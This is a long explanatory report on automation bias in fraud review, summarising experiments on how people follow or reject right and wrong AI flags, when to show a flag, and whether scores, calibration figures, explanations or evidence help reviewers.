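In *Deepfakes*, a student thesis from the London School of Economics, 163 people sorted 16 videos as real or fake. Half the videos were fake, and some participants saw warnings on four of the eight fakes. People sorted about 60% of the videos correctly, and the warnings did not raise their accuracy. This could mean that people ignored the warnings, or that they did better on the marked fakes and worse on the unmarked ones.

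Stronger evidence on omissions comes from software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. Roy and colleagues cite research in which incorrect marks led readers to miss cancers they had recognised without the software. They also cite Povyakalo and colleagues, who found that such software raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. An incomplete set of marks can cause skilled readers to miss more cancers because they would have found more of the unmarked ones themselves. An office that measured only its reviewers' average performance could miss such a decline among its best reviewers.

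### How professionals respond to wrong advice

The closest measurements of how often professionals follow wrong automated advice come from medicine and teaching. Roy and colleagues summarise an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

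The drop partly reflects how much the correct suggestions helped, because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between suggestions and none. The suggestions were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. When the two results are weighted by the number of cases, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time overall and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The very experienced radiologists were therefore about as accurate as the suggestions, and the inexperienced ones would have done better to copy them.

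Teachers followed wrong advice even when the correct answer was in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran the grading experiment that Monash University described. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI system.

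When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it and about 1.6 points away if they thought AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%.

The suggested mark affected teachers more than the label saying who gave it. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still left nearly half of a three-point error uncorrected. They did no better with generous marks, where the average gap was 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI label. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice also made clinicians less accurate, whether it supposedly came from AI or from a human expert.

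It isn't clear why harshness from a machine was more persuasive. Goulas and colleagues argue that strictness made the AI look competent. However, after they had finished grading, the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both situations, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," said Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, as quoted in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

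Wrongly flagging an honest claim is like giving a mark that is too harsh, so the result with teachers suggests that fraud reviewers might let unjust refusals stand. In the experiments on lies, however, people tended to resist accusations. They had only a stranger's statement and a label that amounted to calling someone a liar, whereas the teachers had a checklist and a professional routine for giving low marks. Fraud review resembles both tasks in some ways.

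### Time pressure, workload and the effort of checking

Fraud offices often measure reviewers by how many cases they close, so it matters whether rushing makes them more likely to follow a wrong detector. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did the task alone, then repeated it with an AI estimate at least two weeks later. Each time, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

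The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they also changed correct estimates after seeing wrong ones from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

The time limit did not make such reversals more common. It made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were in a hurry. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

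weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. People generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, but family doctors who judged cancer risk with AI help moved 54% of the way. The AI's estimates influenced the pathology experts almost as much as their own first estimates did, and the time limit increased that influence.

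Moving halfway to the adviser's estimate is sensible when the adviser is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes, because the errors partly cancel out. But the person also takes on half of any large error the adviser makes. If the true share in the example is 40% and the AI estimates 80%, an expert who started at 40% ends up at 60%.

Earlier studies found mixed effects of time pressure, with people relying more on automation in some and less in others. One possible reason is that in some tasks it is quicker to ignore a program's advice than to read it. Time pressure is more likely to increase reliance among an insurer's reviewers, because the flag arrives with the case and accepting it takes no further work.

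Most research linked automation bias to handling several tasks at once, but researchers have since found it in people with only one task. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty of verifying a program's output may itself matter. Checking a flag on a driver's claim, for example, might require a phone call and a wait for camera footage. Fatigue from repeated false alarms can instead lead reviewers to dismiss correct flags.

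Making checks easier may not be enough, though. The Greek teachers could work out the fair mark from the list in a few seconds, but many still stayed close to the wrong one. People may also spend very little time deciding whether to believe the detector. In the deepfake experiment, the typical participant took 22 seconds to judge a video, then 3 seconds to decide whether to change their answer after seeing the detector's estimate.

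Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but not against missing advice. Wrong suggestions hurt inexperienced radiologists most. Pathology experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident working alone, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

### Following wrong verdicts and rejecting right ones

The same person can follow wrong verdicts and reject correct ones, so these results need not conflict with the experiments in which people rejected correct verdicts. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who always saw the algorithm's verdict showed both over-reliance and under-reliance: they followed about half of its wrong verdicts and rejected two-fifths of its correct ones.

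The evidence on radiologists is also mixed. Those in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, but additional information about the patient's situation did. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. A fraud reviewer makes this mistake if a statement seems vague to them, the detector flags it for being vague, and they count this as two reasons for suspicion instead of one.

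A worked example shows why the general level of trust explains so little. Suppose a detector gives a verdict of "honest" or "deceptive" on every case and is right 85% of the time. Anna follows 90% of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. She is correct when she follows a right verdict or rejects a wrong one:

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%

Ben also follows 90% of the right verdicts, but he follows only 40% of the wrong ones and rejects the other 60%:

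0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 85.5%

Ben follows 82.5% of all verdicts, so he trusts the detector less than Anna does, and he is more accurate. A third reviewer, Clara, also follows 82.5% of verdicts but can't tell which ones are right.

| Reviewer | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | All verdicts followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Ben | 90% | 40% | 82.5% | 85.5% |
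| Clara | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Someone who always follows the detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Ben and Clara agree with the detector equally often, but Ben's accuracy is nearly 13 percentage points higher. An office that tracked only agreement rates would miss this difference.

For reviewers like Anna and Clara, more trust always helps if the detector is right more than half the time. When a reviewer follows a share *f* of all verdicts without telling right from wrong, and the detector's accuracy is *d*, the reviewer's accuracy is:

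(1 − *d*) + (2*d* − 1)*f*

When the detector's accuracy *d* is 85%, each extra percentage point of trust adds 0.7 points to a reviewer's accuracy. Training that tells reviewers to trust the detector more can therefore raise their accuracy to 85% at most. Even Ben, who rejects wrong verdicts at six times the rate of right ones, is only half a point more accurate than the detector.

Reviewers who follow a wrong detector may not notice that they are doing so. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who accepted more of a biased AI's advice made more errors and also found the advice more helpful, with a correlation of 0.43. Of the people warned that the AI could make mistakes, 93% later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was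 wrong did not differ significantly. Asking reviewers whether the detector helps them is therefore a poor test of whether it does. An office can learn more from cases in which the truth later came out, by comparing how often its reviewers followed the detector when it was right and when it was wrong.

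## Should the reviewer see the flag before or after judging the case?

People use a detector's output more when they see it before the case than when they see it after forming their own view. Showing the flag earlier therefore helps reviewers more when the detector is right and misleads them more when it is wrong.

### Flags before and after a clip

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested whether the order matters, using clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In its final round, two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, the contestants talk for about 20 seconds. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal.

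In a first experiment, viewers predicted the contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used facial expressions, words, voice, age, gender and the size of the prize was right 65.6% of the time.

The researchers then asked 597 people to watch 20 clips and estimate the chance that the contestant stole, with a possible bonus for good estimates. A control group of 204 saw no flags. The other two groups saw flags on four clips, two marked "very likely to steal" and two "very likely to split". Three of the four flags were right, but participants did not know how accurate the flags were. One of these groups, with 202 people, saw each flag before the clip. The other, with 191, watched the clip, thought about their guess, and saw the flag on the next screen, where they entered their estimate.

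Eight clips had predictions extreme enough to flag. Different participants saw flags on different clips, so the researchers could compare how people judged the same clips with and without a flag.

| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to split" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to steal" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
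| Correct predictions, "likely to split" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct predictions, "likely to steal" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct predictions, other clips | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Early flags influenced people more than twice as much as late ones. People's estimates for the two kinds of flagged clip differed by 38 points with early flags, 16 with late flags and 6 with none. Accuracy on the flagged clips was about 52% without flags and 64% with early flags. It was 55% with late flags, but that gain over no flags could be due to chance. Someone who copied every flag would have been right 75% of the time.

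The overall gain in accuracy from early flags, from 54.4% to 59.2%, overstates their benefit, because about half of it comes from clips that had no flag. The early group was already more accurate before it saw any flags, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute to chance.

They attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who has just read "very likely to steal" watches for signs of lying, while someone who has already decided that the contestant seems honest compares the flag with that view and gives it less weight. Participants' own accounts fit this explanation, as 71% of the early group said they had followed the algorithm or combined it with their own judgement, compared with 35% of the late group. The two groups gave similar estimates of the flags' accuracy and spent about the same time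 on each clip, so neither distrust nor laziness explains the difference.

But the experiment did not record what people looked for in the clips, so the results could also come from anchoring, where people start from the first estimate they see and adjust it too little. The distinction matters in a fraud office because a reviewer who reads a statement looking for lies may also ask the claimant different questions.

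Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that timing could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether people take advice from algorithms. They list nine studies in which the advice came early and influenced people, and four in which it came late and had little effect. One of the four is by Kleinberg and Verschuere, whose judges read each answer before using the classifier's score. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *First Impressions*, where they showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries swayed opinions more when people saw them before the reviews, and people often underestimated the effect on their own opinions.

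### Early output that is wrong

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied whether people judged simulated court cases before or after seeing the AI's assessment. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment before they confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only about 3% of the time.

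In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The others gave their verdict first and then confirmed or changed the rating.

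When the AI was wrong, 66% of people who judged first reached the right verdict themselves, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the AI was right, 35% of those who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who saw its assessment first.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed only the harm from wrong assessments. When witnesses cleared a defendant, people who had seen a wrong assessment rated the defendant's guilt at 28 on a 100-point scale, compared with 18 for people who had not. Correct assessments made no significant difference. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct support is less useful than it may seem. But they had also removed the ambiguous testimony, so participants could work out the answers unaided and correct advice had little to add.

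Judging first did not protect people's final verdicts. In the first experiment, the share of the judge-first group with the right verdict fell from 66% to 43% after they saw the wrong assessment. That was not significantly better than the other group's 34%. Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 ended on "medium" probability of guilt. A fraud reviewer who has correctly cleared a claim might similarly switch to "investigate further" when the flag appears.

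Late output therefore had a large effect on these mock judges and a small one on the game-show viewers, possibly because the judges had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, whereas the viewers entered their own estimates and could ignore the flag.

### Making people think first

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the flag is one kind of cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and other steps that interrupt quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice with 199 online participants. Each looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

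The researchers tried three forcing designs, in which people had to click to see the suggestion, make a decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs only partly offset the harm from wrong suggestions. On a stricter measure that also counted the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no reason in this experiment to prefer judging first to a simple delay.

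Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People relied less on the AI's good suggestions as well as its bad ones.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Across all the designs, people handled wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the reviewers who most need to improve might benefit least.

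Later tests in professional work found a similar trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

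The flag had an effect beyond that of the score. The AI flagged every finding that it scored at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the scores were nearly the same. Those who judged the case before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%.

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and those 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with. They were right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer first and 94% for the AI alone. They also found the AI less useful than the radiologists who saw its answer first did.

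Judging first seems to add only a modest amount of time. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, cases took 688 seconds when clinicians judged before seeing the AI's opinion and 631 when they saw it first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out participants who had not followed the instructions.

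Time pressure makes the order matter more. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested people on logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. When people had to hurry, seeing the advice before judging made them faster than the other arrangements did, but they also followed more wrong advice. People who over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second, so an office may be able to identify the reviewers who would benefit most from judging first.

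A less demanding variant shows the output only when it contradicts the reviewer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants who judged first and saw only contradictions were right 93.2% of the time, slightly above the AI but not significantly better than when they saw its answer from the start. This design gives no warning when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong.

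### Choosing the order

The choice depends first on how often the output is right. Suppose early output adds *g* points to reviewers' accuracy when it is right and takes away *l* points when it is wrong, compared with judging first. If the output is right with probability *p*, showing it early is better when:

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

For the findings that Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to agree about most, early output added 2 points when it was right and subtracted 4 when it was wrong, so the threshold is 4/6, or 67%. These differences are small and come from only 19 people, so the 67% is an illustration.

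For a reviewer of flagged claims, *p* is the detector's precision. The insurer in the earlier example had 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, a precision of 15%, so its reviewers would do better to judge first if all errors cost the same. With the same gains and losses, showing the flag first would be better only if a missed fraud cost more than 11 times as much as a wrongful refusal (495 × 4 compared with 90 × 2).

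Hiding the flag is hard if only flagged claims reach reviewers, because they know that every claim they see was flagged. The insurer could still withhold the score and the reasons, or mix some unflagged claims into the queue, though reviewing those would add work.

Judging first is useful only if the reviewer's first judgement contains information, so skill matters. The game-show viewers were barely better than chance and had little to lose by first seeing a flag that was right 75% of the time. A fraud reviewer who can check repair bills has more to contribute. But some experience is not enough to protect reviewers from wrong output shown early. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, barely more than beginners did, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

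Encouraging reviewers to disagree with a good detector does harm if, like Clara in the earlier example, they can't tell which of its verdicts are right. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so their overrides introduced about twice as many errors as they fixed.

The order should also suit the person's task. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed people headlines with "true" or "false" tags and tested their beliefs a week later. Tags shown after the headline reduced wrong classifications by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown with it and 5.7% for tags shown before it (World Economic Forum, *How timing could be the key to combatting misinformation online*, 2021). This supports late labels for readers who need to remember a correct answer, but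 it is weak evidence about reviewers, who must decide at once whether a fallible flag is right.

### What a first judgement makes it possible to measure

An office that records only final decisions can't tell whether a reviewer followed the flag or would have reached the same decision anyway. A recorded first judgement separates the two whenever the reviewer and the detector disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes, and the figures that Kokje and colleagues published show how often each occurred when people saw only contradictions:

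| First judgement | Detector | Final decision | Outcome | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the detector | 5.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Under-reliance | 4.0% |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance | 4.7% |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance | 0.9% |

When their first answer differed from the AI's, these people corrected 59% of their mistakes and gave up 16% of their correct answers, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the other 85% or so of trials they agreed with the AI from the start, so those trials can't be used to measure reliance.

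The record is more useful if it includes the reviewer's confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, although the analysis covered only 27 people. An office could use the ratings to check whether its confident reviewers are right more often or just less willing to change their answers.

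An office can fill in these categories only for cases where the truth later came out. The radiologists' reluctance to revise their first judgements shows that asking for one also changes how reviewers use the detector. An office that prefers to show flags early could ask for first judgements on a random sample of claims and compare the results with those for the rest.

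## What should be shown with the flag: a score, reasons or evidence?

An office can show only a label with the flag, such as "likely deceptive", or it can add the detector's usual accuracy, a score for the case, the reasons for the score, or evidence about the claim itself. More detail tends to make reviewers follow the detector more often, which helps only if the detector is usually right. Few displays have helped people tell when the detector is right and when it is wrong.

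### Labels and stated accuracy

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, compared several displays for helping people tell TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes that paid workers wrote. The detector was trained on 80% of the reviews and correctly classified 87% of the rest. For each display, 80 people judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

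| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The detector's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the detector is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The detector alone) | 87.0% |

The label alone raised people's accuracy by 11 points, and the statement about the detector's accuracy added another 13. People were still 12 points less accurate than the detector.

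The researchers then gave other groups false accuracy figures for the same detector. People told it was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time followed it a little less than those told 87%, but more than people who saw no figure. On an even mix of reviews, a detector that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the 50% figure should have made people ignore it. When the display added that 50% meant the detector was correct 5 out of 10 times, people followed the label about 10% less often and were about as accurate as people who saw only the label.

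Lai and Tan's detector was good, so anything that made people trust it more also made them more accurate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested what happens when the advice is often wrong. Its 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants picked the honest one, saw an AI's choice, and could switch to it. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three out of five. Guessing would be right one time in three.

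Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy changed their answers on 22% to 25% of the transcripts, regardless of how accurate it was. With the worst AI, which was right on only one transcript in five, their accuracy fell by 5 points. Participants who knew how often that AI was right changed their answers on 14% of the transcripts, and their accuracy did not fall. With the best AI, accuracy rose by about 10 points whether or not participants knew how good it was. Those who were not told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about three times in five, so telling people the accuracy changed their behaviour only when the AI was worse than that.

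The disclosed figure described the five transcripts the participant was judging. An office knows only how its detector did on past claims, so its figure will be less reliable.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong figure to give a fraud reviewer who sees only flagged claims. At the insurer in the earlier example, that reviewer needs the detector's 15% precision instead of its 95% accuracy. Lai and Tan's result suggests giving precision as a count, such as "about 15 of every 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent".

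### Scores

A score describes the case in front of the reviewer, while an accuracy figure describes the detector in general. Whether it appears as a percentage or a coloured band, it misleads the reviewer if it is badly calibrated. To check calibration, an office takes past cases with known outcomes, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share of cases that turned out to be deceptive. Researchers often summarise the gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE):

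ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |share deceptive in group *m* − average score in group *m*|

Here *n* is the number of cases and *n*ₘ the number in group *m*. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims score 10%, and 2% of those are fraudulent. The other 100 score 70%, and 30% of those are fraudulent. The gaps between score and fraud rate are 8 and 40 points, so the error is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 11.2 points. This average is much smaller than the 40-point gap among high-scoring claims, which are the ones a reviewer sees.

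The check requires outcomes for claims that nobody flagged, so the office has to investigate a random sample of them. It also has to repeat the check when the share of fraud changes. Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a program that scores every claim at 1% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the fraudulent ones.

Reviewers might learn from experience to correct a badly calibrated score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, an AI named the more common colour in a brief animation of dots and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time.

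People learned quickly to allow for an AI that was consistently too confident. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, close to the 86% reached by people whose AI gave sensible confidence figures and the 88% reached by people whose AI was underconfident. People had the most trouble with an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants still scored 60% or less over the last 20 rounds.

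Li and Steyvers describe what people learn with two numbers, *b* and *w*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The AI's stated confidence is *c*, and *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The person's general trust in the AI is *b*, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. People with the overconfident AI learned to trust it less in general, which lowered *b*.

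Correcting a fraud score for the wrong base rate, as in the earlier example where a score of 70% should have been about 2%, is the same kind of adjustment, with *w* = 1 and *b* = log(1/99), or about −4.6. This adjustment is much larger than the one in the experiment. The overconfident AI had an even chance of being right when it stated a confidence of about 75%, but the fraud score would have to reach 99% before fraud was as likely as not.

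Unlike the participants, fraud reviewers also seldom find out soon afterwards whether they were right. An office should therefore correct the scores in the software instead of expecting reviewers to do it in their heads.

### Reasons

Detectors usually give reasons by marking the features of a case that pushed its score up or down. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the heatmap shaded the ten words in a review that most influenced the detector's score. When people saw the shading without the detector's label, their accuracy improved only slightly. They had little idea what the shaded words indicated, and one participant decided that reviews with many uses of "my" and "I" were fake because they had seen that pattern in a practice example.

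With the label, the heatmap raised accuracy by nearly 11 points, but mostly by making people agree with the detector more. People who saw both agreed with the detector on 78.7% of reviews. If they had agreed with right and wrong verdicts equally often, they would have been right 71.2% of the time. They were right 72.5% of the time, so they showed almost no skill at telling which verdicts were wrong. Even shading randomly chosen words made people follow the detector more often.

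Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, used Lai and Tan's data to separate what an explanation could add from what people gained. They start with an ideal reader who knows exactly how every feature of a review relates to whether it is fake. A program computes the explanation from the review and the verdict, so the explanation contains nothing that this reader doesn't already have. If *R* is the ideal reader's expected score, then:

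*R*(review, verdict, explanation) = *R*(review, verdict)

People overlook much of the information in a review, so an explanation can help by pointing it out. The most it can add is the difference between the ideal reader's score and the best score achievable from people's own decisions.

For hotel reviews, this difference was large. Guo and colleagues estimate that the decisions of people who saw no explanation captured only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that the ideal reader could achieve. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 points, similar reviews by 8 and random shading by 7, but most of the potential gain remained unused. On these estimates, only about 3 of the heatmap's 10 points came from its choice of words, and even that could be chance because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

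The same analysis found almost no room for improvement in an experiment where people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained little that people had not already taken into account and changed accuracy by at most two points. Before buying an explanation tool, an office could run this check by recording reviewers' unaided decisions on a sample of cases and estimating how much useful information they miss.

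### Two tests with the same fraud analysts

Two studies tested explanations with professional fraud analysts and real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's detector approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones automatically, and analysts decide the uncertain ones.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three analysts to accept or decline 1,300 of these payments. The analysts judged 200 from the payment details alone, 200 with the detector's score as well, and 900 with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, 300 for each. These methods calculate in different ways how much each feature contributed to the score. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

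The analysts were most accurate with the payment details alone, at 62%. Adding the score made them a quarter faster but cut their accuracy to 51%. Adding explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%. The researchers concluded that explanations recovered some of the accuracy lost by showing the score, although the difference between explanations and the score alone could be due to chance.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Jesus and colleagues had chosen payments so that half were fraudulent, but the new study used 15%, the true share among the payments that analysts reviewed. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The study tested each display on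 500 payments and added two displays with fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The most important change was in how the researchers measured success. Jesus and colleagues had counted correct decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong ones:

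revenue lost = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of refused honest payments) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

An honest customer is worth four times the payment, because the retailer also expects later business worth three times the payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the retailer an average of 0.8 times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), because the customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of taking the later business elsewhere. Approving a fraud costs three times the payment, because it also attracts more fraud and penalties from card companies.

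| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
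| Score and random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the second study, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, and the explanations only slowed them down. Analysts decided no better with real explanations than with fake ones, even though they rated the information as much poorer when the explanation was fake. Real explanations also made them more confident, raising the share of decisions they were sure of from 24% with the score alone to between 27% and 36%.

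Showing the score made analysts more accurate but did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because almost all of the gain came from refusing fewer honest payments, which is the cheaper error. Accuracy is also a misleading measure here, as it was in the insurer's example. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display. But if fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size, that person would lose about 13% of revenue, more than the analysts lost with any display.

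The unrealistic share of fraud probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Without a score, analysts in the first study approved about three-quarters of payments, which is reasonable when 15% are fraudulent but a poor habit when half are. The evidence that the score reduced accuracy was also weak by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

The second study also has limits. Everyone saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the extra speed. Each display included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% to 41% with a real explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but if real, it would matter a great deal to a retailer.

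Explanations have also failed to help people check documents. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) asked people to check legal claims against contracts with a model that was right about 90% of the time. Showing highlighted text or influential training examples did not lead to better decisions than showing just the model's verdict and confidence. That baseline is the fair comparison for any explanation, because a display with reasons nearly always includes a verdict too.

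### Evidence

A reviewer can use evidence without trusting the detector. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared evidence with explanations on factual claims that people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims, with either no help or one of four kinds of help. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT based its verdicts on the same passages and was right on 78% of the claims.

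| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
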